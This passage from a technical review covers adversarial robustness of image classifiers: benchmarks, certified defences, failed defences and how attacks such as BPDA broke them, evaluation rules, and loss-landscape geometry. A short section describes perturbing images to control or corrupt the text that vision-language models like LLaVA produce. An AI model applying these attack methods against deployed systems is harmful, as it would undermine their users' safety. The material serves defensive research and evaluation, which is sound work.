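Three team members then classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled that network, and were right on about 64% of them on average. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some showed a different object, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer for those images.

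Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, and the match between their accuracy and the ceiling could be a coincidence. But the invalid images show a weakness in the benchmark, in that a budget of 8/255 is slightly too large for pictures this small. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, but the attack still succeeds on about one valid image in five.

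### The best figures now

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard no longer shows the best published results.

| Test | Best on RobustBench | Best result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 71.0% |

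These are AutoAttack results, except for the leaderboard's CIFAR-100 figure, which a newer attack lowered by 0.01 points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

The three CIFAR results in the last column are from Wu and colleagues, who used TRADES with synthetic images and replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer. Longer training substantially improved their large transformer's CIFAR-10 result, from 72.17% after the equivalent of 2,000 passes through the dataset to 74.97% after 10,000. At the speed they report, the longer run would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips. Their 1.3-point improvement over the 2024 record is consistent with the slow progress that the scaling laws predict.

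The ImageNet figure of 71.0% comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which used a method called AdvXL to train a transformer with about a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. The model beat the previous record by 11.4 points, a far larger jump than any on CIFAR-10 in recent years, which suggests that earlier ImageNet models were too small and trained on too little data. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two figures don't show that ImageNet is nearly as easy to defend.

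The leaderboard's l2 and ImageNet figures need some caution because both come from MeanSparse, a method that takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget, MeanSparse appeared to raise the 73.71% network to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that computed gradients using a smooth stand-in for the added operation lowered the figure to 73.10%. The same happened with two other networks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards. All three modified networks ended up slightly less robust than the originals, so the apparent improvement probably came from gradient masking.

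### Lost clean accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where published figures existed for the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. These averages include many old models, the ordinary figures come from different training recipes, and some of the robust models had extra data. But a direct comparison in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found a similar loss of about 10 points on ImageNet.

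Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Their example has one strong input and many weak ones. Suppose the strong input equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time, and each of 2,500 weak inputs is random noise of standard deviation 1, shifted by 0.06 towards the label. Averaging the weak inputs reduces the noise to 0.02, a third of the shift, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who moves every input by 0.12 away from the label reverses the shifts, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. On such data, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

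Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the label alternates along a line at intervals of length ε. An attack can fool the perfect classifier at every point, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is still right half the time. This example is less convincing, because any step within the budget that fools the perfect classifier also changes the true label.

The example of Tsipras and colleagues is sound, but it shows only that accuracy and robustness can conflict on some data. How much they conflict on photographs is an empirical question, and human vision suggests that the conflict is less severe there than in the example.

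Another explanation for the lost accuracy is that networks have too few images to learn from. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with self-training. An ordinary network first labels additional images, and the robust network then learns to predict those labels even when the images are perturbed. The robust network can thereby gain some of the ordinary network's accuracy.

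Later results mostly support this reply. From TRADES to the transformer of Wu and colleagues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53% to 75% and clean accuracy from 85% to 95.8%. Both could not have risen if the early losses had been unavoidable. The TRADES factor also matters less when data are plentiful. For a smaller transformer, raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% but barely changed robust accuracy, which went from 71.2% to 70.7%.

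Robust networks are still less accurate than the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer training images per class, the best ordinary network reaches 96.1% and the robust transformer reaches 82.5%. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable.

### Protection up to the budget

Adversarial training protects networks against the perturbations used in training but offers little protection beyond them. The networks trained by Mądry and colleagues were at least as accurate against perturbations below the training limit as against those at the limit. Their accuracy fell against larger perturbations, and on MNIST it dropped sharply just past the training limit of 0.3. A network that resists perturbations measured in one norm also may not resist those measured in another.

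Networks can be trained for a larger budget, but they lose more accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that its own single-step method reached 89% clean and 76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, but only 71% clean and 32% robust accuracy at 12/255. Choosing a budget therefore requires guessing how strong attacks will be, and preparing for stronger ones lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

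### Vision-language models

Many systems that answer questions about pictures rely on CLIP, an image encoder trained on photographs and their captions. LLaVA, for example, passes CLIP's output to a language model. An attacker can therefore control the text these systems produce, or make it wrong, by perturbing the picture.

Researchers first tried to make CLIP more robust by briefly fine-tuning it on perturbed images. One such method, FARE, keeps the fine-tuned encoder's outputs close to the original's so that the language model can still use them. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) instead replaced the encoder with much larger ones that were adversarially trained from the start. With the original CLIP, LLaVA performed best on clean images but failed completely under attack. Among the robust versions, FARE performed best on clean images but was much less robust than the large encoders. Attackers also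 tried to make the system output a sentence of their choice. FARE prevented this, but its captions got worse as the perturbations grew, while one of the large encoders still produced good captions.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) goes further and trains CLIP adversarially on DataComp-1B. To save compute, it starts with small images and a two-step attack, and uses larger images and four steps only at the end. It then continues adversarial training while the system learns to follow instructions about images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also uses adversarial training by default at this later stage, and several of the encoders it tests are the AdvXL models from 2024. Researchers building such systems can therefore increasingly reuse an adversarially trained encoder instead of repeating the part of the defence that takes the most compute.

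## Which other defences survive an attacker who knows them?

Adversarially trained networks have held up better than most defences under years of stronger attacks, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no better one exists. A certified defence computes a radius around each input within which it can prove that no perturbation changes the predicted label, whatever the attacker knows. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound.

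Exact proofs of robustness are impractical for large networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this problem by changing the classifier so that a much simpler proof applies.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To label an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of x and returns the class that f predicts most often:

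g(x) = the most probable class of f(x + η), where each value of η has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

An attacker who shifts x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Let pA be the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an l2 length below R can change the prediction of g, where

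R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof uses the base classifier that would lose votes fastest as the image moves. With two classes, this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability for the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the prediction can change. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be a neural network of any size. The bound is tight, because for any longer perturbation the prediction would change for some base classifier with the same two probabilities.

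Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the bound is above one half, set pB to one minus the bound and return the class and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

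Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the procedure can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ.

The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, as their ImageNet results show:

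| l2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Later methods use a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2022 that this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at a radius of 0.5. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier still performs best on CIFAR-10 at radii below 0.5, but its performance drops faster at larger radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between images, which gives strong results at both small and large radii with a modest increase in computation.

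The guarantee is much weaker for attackers who may change every pixel. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to an l-infinity budget of only 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Covering the usual 8/255 this way would require an l2 radius of 1.74.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a network's class scores have this property under the l2 norm, and the top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin m. The label then can't change under any perturbation shorter than

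m / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 allows for a perturbation that lowers the top score while raising the runner-up. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.71, the radius is about 0.5. The calculation needs only one pass through the network and, unlike smoothing, has no sampling error.

The network needs a large margin relative to its Lipschitz constant, L, and its designer needs to know L. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because the margin and L both grow tenfold. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound on L. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. In an ordinary network, the product is usually much larger than L. Twenty layers that can each double some input give a bound of about a million, even if no input is doubled by every layer.

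Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. Orthogonal weight matrices are especially useful because they preserve all lengths, which keeps the bound tight and prevents differences between classes from shrinking in the linear layers.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, noted that most earlier systems had no more than 32 million weights and gained little from growing larger. Their training method multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation at every step, which keeps it orthogonal apart from small numerical errors that they correct periodically. They also replaced the usual convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. They trained networks with one to two billion weights,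 which exceeded the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet by up to 8 points at a radius of 1.

This method shows that a geometric constraint on weights can protect against changes to inputs. The proof works because the constraint limits how much each layer can amplify an input change. Flatness, by contrast, limits how much the loss rises when the weights change, so any link between flatness and input robustness needs a separate argument.

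A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but Brau and colleagues stress that the prediction may still be wrong. The certificate also covers only the stated norm and radius. It can help even after an attacker has altered the image. If the attacker changed the image by at most ε in that norm, and the altered image has a certified radius of at least ε, the original image must have the same predicted label.

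### Defences that failed

Defences without proofs have a poor record. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, all accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The team broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. They couldn't reduce the accuracy of the other two, adversarial training and a close relative of it, below the claimed levels.

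The seven defences disrupted gradients in three ways, each of which has a standard remedy:

- **Steps without a useful gradient**, such as rounding. The attacker runs the network forwards as usual, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- **Random steps.** The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
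- **Very long computations**, through which gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem to bypass the long computation, or uses BPDA.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or 80% when combined with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47%. This is probably because the encoding weakened the attack used in training.

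In the later study, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they targeted, including the diversity-promoting ensemble ADP, and described how they developed each attack. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and its gradient is nearly useless. The designers argued that this would stop gradient-based attacks, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version.

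Tramèr and colleagues first noticed that the designers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and hadn't tried attacks that rely on the model's scores or labels alone. They ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. When they plotted the loss near an image, they found that it was made up of small plateaus separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient on one plateau gave no information about the next. Their final attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%.

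Hiding the weights doesn't make most such defences effective. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) tested nine defences, including k-Winners-Take-All, against attackers who could only query the model and use its training data. The attackers used a substitute model, as in the attack on MetaMind's classifier. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

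### A multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more promising defence in 2024. Their network receives noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and makes a prediction from each of several internal layers. It combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents any one layer from dominating. The defence needs no adversarial training. Attacks that started from a blank image produced patterns resembling the target class, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

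Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding one improvement at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
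| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to about 14%. The tests used only 100 images per dataset, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The first big drop came from removing CrossMax from the attacker's copy of the model, so CrossMax had been masking the gradients.

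A simple check would have given an early warning that the original evaluation's attack was too weak. The team retrained the network's last layer so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the same attack on the modified network. The attack found an adversarial example only 60% of the time.

The attack in the first version of the attackers' report also had a bug. It ran in several stages, each of which measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the final perturbations could be ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected attack.

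### Classifiers that read weights

Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, studied systems that classify an image from a network's weights. For each image, the system fits a small network that reproduces the picture from pixel coordinates, then passes the fitted weights to a classifier. An attacker who perturbs the image has to work out how the change will affect the fitting.

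At a budget of 8/256, standard attacks made these classifiers look surprisingly robust:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 89.1% |
| PGD through the fitting process | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| AutoAttack | 94.8% | 64.5% |
| BPDA | 9.2% | 16.3% |

BPDA computes the gradient as if the fitting process left its input unchanged. It reduced accuracy on MNIST to about the level of guessing, and Shor and colleagues conclude that the earlier robustness came mainly from obfuscated gradients. The classifiers are still described as "inherently robust to adversarial attacks" in the 2026 journal abstract.

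The results of the standard attacks were already a reason to doubt the defence. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 32/256, PGD through the whole process left 48% accuracy, while AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, left only 5%. Shor and colleagues also argue that the time an attack takes is a practical barrier, since PGD took 150 seconds per image and classification took 1.5 seconds. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, because a slower attack doesn't make a classifier more robust.

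The BPDA result also needs checking. Accuracy on MNIST was 9.5% at a budget of 4/256 and 7.6% at 32/256, so the smallest budget tested already caused almost all of the damage. This is surprising because attacks on MNIST usually need much larger perturbations. The figures would be more convincing if the perturbations were measured separately, as the team that attacked the ensemble learned to do.

### Rules for testing defences based on weight-space geometry

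A flat loss surface in weight space is a reason to test a defence, but it is no more a proof of robustness than the ensemble's meaningful-looking gradients were. Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from errors in past evaluations, and warned that a defence can pass every item and still be useless. Their advice and the cases above suggest eight rules for defences that choose or move a network's weights:

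1. **Attack the final weights.** The attacker should know these weights and how the defender found them. Examples computed on earlier weights test only transfer. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and queries can't reveal it, but a set of weights rarely meets both conditions.
2. **Attack every weight setting in use.** If the defence switches between networks at random, the attacker should average gradients over them. If it combines their outputs, the attacker should target the combination and also try simpler versions of it.
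3. **Use a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.** Some weight changes merely enlarge the scores, which can defeat attacks that use cross-entropy.
4. **Check that the attack has converged.** Doubling the number of steps should make little difference, and none of the five warning signs of gradient masking should appear.
5. **Combine attacks image by image.** As in AutoAttack, an image should count as robust only if every attack fails. Reporting the accuracy under the single best attack can hide images that only another attack can fool.
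6. **Compare like with like.** The baseline should have the same architecture, data and training budget, and the evaluation should report clean accuracy for both networks. If the method includes adversarial training, the comparison should be with adversarial training alone, since some additions have made it worse.
7. **Test the attack as well.** It should succeed on a network known to be vulnerable, and a separate program should check the size of the saved perturbations. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that many assessments still use unverified implementations and unequal amounts of computation.
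8. **Look for weaknesses elsewhere.** New attacks should cover images that played no part in choosing the weights, as well as other norms and larger budgets. An attack outside the defence's stated limits doesn't refute its original claim, but it can show whether the method removed a weakness or moved it.

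## What do flat and invariant directions in weight space mean?

Near the end of training, some changes to a network's weights raise the loss steeply and others hardly affect it. Defences based on weight-space geometry either look for weights where the loss is flat in every direction, or move the weights in directions that hardly matter for the training data. Whether either approach can help against an attacker depends on what stays the same when the weights move.

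### Curvature and sharpness

The loss Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average loss L(w) with respect to the weights. For p weights it is a p × p matrix, and its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the direction of its eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

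Sharpness measures how much the loss rises near the current weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, study two versions:

- **Average-case sharpness** is the mean rise when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ. For small ρ it is about ρ²/2 times the trace.
- **Worst-case sharpness** is the largest rise that any weight change of length ρ or less can cause. At a minimum, and for small ρ, it is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue.

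The worst small change to a network's weights can raise the loss far more than a random change of the same size, just as an adversarial perturbation of an image can raise it far more than random noise. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all others. The worst weight change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while a random change of the same length raises it by 0.0000005 on average. To find the worst change in real networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues applied AutoAttack's version of PGD to the weights instead of the image.

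### The rescaling example

A network with two weights is enough to show why these measures can mislead. Let

f(x) = a · max(0, bx)

and fit it to the single point x = 1, y = 1 with half the squared error as the loss. For positive b, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², so every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits perfectly. At any such pair, the rows of the Hessian for (a, b) are (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², so the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both a² + b².

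| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function, for every x | max(0, x) | max(0, x) |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest rise in loss for a weight change of length 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Change in x needed to lower the output from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an output above 0.5 means "yes", an attacker has to move x by the same distance in both cases to change the answer. The curvature is 50 times as high in the second case, but the function and all its adversarial examples are the same.

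The rescaling leaves the function unchanged because max(0, αz) = α · max(0, z) for any positive α, so multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by α cancels out if the weights out of it are divided by α. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) applies this to whole layers. Multiplying a layer's weights by α divides the curvature for that layer by α². In the example, b shrinks to a tenth, so the curvature along b rises from 1 to 100, while the curvature along a falls from 1 to 0.01. The paper proves that for any minimum of a ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian, some rescaling makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function.

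Worst-case sharpness over a fixed radius has the same problem. Once a layer's weights are small enough, a change within the radius can set them all to zero, so the output no longer depends on the input. This happens in the second column of the table when b is lowered from 0.1 to 0.

Dinh and colleagues wrote about generalisation (performance on new data), but their argument applies equally to robustness. An exact symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the output the same on every input. The gradients with respect to the input then stay the same too, so old adversarial examples still work and a new white-box attack finds the same ones. An exact symmetry therefore can't make a network more or less robust. Raw flatness alone doesn't determine robustness either, because rescaling the weights can make the more robust of two networks the sharper one.

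Rescaling can't make the example network flatter than it is at a = b = 1, where a² + b² is smallest. But multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a constant can lower the curvature of its loss without changing any predicted label. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that once a network classifies all its training data correctly, scaling up its scores keeps pushing both cross-entropy and sharpness towards zero. For example, for a two-class classifier with score wx and a positive example at x = 1, the curvature is about 0.1 at w = 2 and 0.000000002 at w = 20, but the decision boundary stays at x = 0.

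### Three kinds of invariance

In the rescaling example, moving along the curve ab = 1 keeps the output the same for every x. Moving along most flat directions in a large network is not guaranteed to do this. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) separately defines weight changes that preserve a quantity on every input, on a particular batch of data, or only on average.

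Exact symmetries come from the network's architecture. Besides rescaling, the best-known one is permutation, which swaps hidden neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Permutation reorders the rows and columns of the Hessian, so unlike rescaling, it doesn't change the trace or eigenvalues. Transformers have further symmetries, because a change to one weight matrix in an attention layer can cancel a change to another.

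Moving a network's weights along a functionally invariant direction barely changes its outputs on a given data set, but may change them on other inputs. For example, if a ReLU neuron is inactive on every training image, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the outputs on those images. If an adversarial perturbation activates the neuron, the output then depends on those weights.

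Moving along an invariant direction can make a classifier more or less robust without changing its training outputs or the curvature of the loss. For example, suppose a linear classifier labels inputs by the sign of the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with targets 1 and −1. The second input is always zero in the data, so any value of w₂ fits equally well. With weights (1, 0), an attacker has to move a training point by a distance of 1 to reach the decision boundary. With weights (1, 5), a distance of 0.2 is enough, which is a fivefold difference in robustness. The Hessian of the squared error is the same in both cases, with a trace of 1.

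Large networks have many such directions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a network gives each image ten scores, so there are 500,000 numbers to hold constant. A network with 79 million weights, like one in the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, has at least 78.5 million independent directions in which none of these numbers changes to first order. Rescaling accounts for only about one direction per hidden neuron or filter. Nearly all the others exist because the training data are limited, and moving along them could change the outputs on perturbed images.

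The weakest kind of invariance preserves only the average loss, so the loss can rise on one image while it falls on another. Suppose a linear model should output 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With weights (1, 0), it outputs 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. With weights (0, 1), it outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The average loss is the same for both settings, and a curved path between them keeps it constant. If the average squared error is exactly zero, every individual error is also zero, so the loss can't rise on one input and fall on another. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so small trade-offs between inputs are always possible.

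A small Hessian eigenvalue guarantees only that small steps along its eigenvector barely change the average loss. A method meant to preserve a network's behaviour therefore needs to track the network's outputs. The method of functionally invariant paths does this by measuring how much each step changes the outputs.

### Measures that withstand rescaling

The rescaling problem also arises in ordinary training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network with batches of 128 and 8,192 images. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked flat and the large-batch solution looked sharp. With weight decay, the order reversed, although the small-batch network was more accurate on new images both times. The network with smaller weights looked sharper because a step of fixed size changes small weights by a larger proportion.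 The size of the weights did not affect the function because the network normalised each layer's output.

Their remedy, filter normalisation, scales the steps to match the weights. A filter is the set of weights that produces one neuron or one channel of a convolution. They draw a random direction d and rescale each of its filters dᵢ to the length of the network's corresponding filter wᵢ:

dᵢ ← (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖wᵢ‖

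Plots of the loss along these directions showed smaller differences between the two solutions, and the flatter one was now also more accurate.

In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) turned the same idea into a measure called adaptive sharpness. In its element-wise form, each weight may change in proportion to its own size, so a 10% change at a = 10, b = 0.1 means 1 for a and 0.01 for b. They proved that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the loss. In the example, the curvature in these relative units is 2 at both settings. Across networks they trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test loss was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness.

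Relative sharpness, from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* by Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), is in its simplest form the squared norm of one layer's weights times the trace of that layer's Hessian. (They call it relative flatness, although a larger value means a sharper minimum.) For either layer of the example it is a²b², which is 1 at both settings. Their reason for including the weight norm is an identity that links weights to features. If φ is the vector of features entering a layer with weights w, then for any matrix A,

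w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ

Changing the features by a certain proportion thus has the same effect as a matching change to the weights, so relative sharpness is more directly linked to changes in the input than the other measures are. After the first layer, however, the features are a complicated function of the image.

Sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling can still disagree. For the linear classifier with one useless input, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 5) makes the classifier less robust and raises relative sharpness from 1 to 26. Element-wise adaptive sharpness stays the same, because changing w₂ by any amount leaves the training loss unchanged. Both measures still approach zero as the scores are scaled up under cross-entropy. One remedy, used by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is to divide the scores for each image by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

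Another approach is to remove the symmetries before measuring flatness. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) scale the incoming weights of every hidden neuron to length 1 and compensate in the next layer, which turns a = 10, b = 0.1 back into a = b = 1. To compare two networks, they then reorder the neurons of one to match those of the other. They also count wrong labels instead of measuring the loss, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter.

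More recent work treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point in a smaller space, the quotient space. In the example, that point is the product ab, and the loss ½(ab − 1)² always has a curvature of 1 with respect to it. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) computes this kind of curvature for small quadratic models, but it remains difficult to estimate reliably for more general networks. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that, for models that fit their data perfectly, a form of stability during training implies flatness in the quotient space, which implies that the output varies smoothly with the input, which implies good generalisation. The link to inputs is promising, but the proof only covers accuracy on new data, not accuracy under attack.

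A sharpness measure can be unaffected by rescaling and still fail to predict generalisation. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to generalisation. Kwon and colleagues reported a stronger correlation, but in a much smaller-scale setting.

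### Mode connectivity

Two networks trained separately on the same data usually end up far apart in weight space. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found that simple curves of low loss often connect such solutions. This is called mode connectivity. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define it as a path w(t) from w₁ to w₂ along which the loss never rises above a straight line between the losses at its ends:

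L(w(t)) ≤ (1 − t) · L(w₁) + t · L(w₂), for every t between 0 and 1

In the rescaling example, the two settings are connected by the curve ab = 1, along which the loss is always zero. But the straight line between them passes through a = 5.5 and b = 0.55, where the output at x = 1 is about 3 and the loss is about 2. Symmetry can thus create a loss barrier on the straight line between two copies of the same function. After removing rescaling and permutation, Pittorino and colleagues could connect nearly all their solutions by paths with a single bend and almost no training errors. They also found that flatter solutions lay closer together.

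Networks connected by a path of low loss can work in different ways. Lubana and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box, whose position depended on the class, and another on images without the box. The first network relied on the boxes and lost much of its accuracy when their positions were random, while the second ignored them. Loss stayed low along a simple curve between the two networks, but not along a straight line, even after reordering the neurons. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must rely on different features of the input if no straight low-loss path connects them after allowing for symmetries.

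They used this idea to change what a network relies on. They trained the network with boxes on 60% of the images, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 75.7% accuracy on images without boxes, but only 23.6% when boxes appeared in random positions. Their method also pushed the weights away from any solution with a straight low-loss path to the original, and trained the network to represent images with and without boxes similarly. It gave 74.1% and 73.4% on the same two tests. The boxes are a much simpler weakness than adversarial perturbations, and the method requires knowing which feature to remove. Still, the result shows that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary data can differ greatly in how they respond to changed inputs.

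### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it for a class of models F, a training objective J and a tolerance γ:

R(γ) = { f in F : J(f) ≤ J(best model) + γ }

The objective is the training loss, sometimes with a complexity penalty, and the tolerance typically corresponds to a 1% to 3% drop in accuracy. The set contains functions, so two weight settings related by an exact symmetry count as one member. Members needn't be connected by a path or lie in flat regions of the loss. For the linear classifier with one useless input, every value of w₂ gives a member, so the set includes both robust and fragile classifiers.

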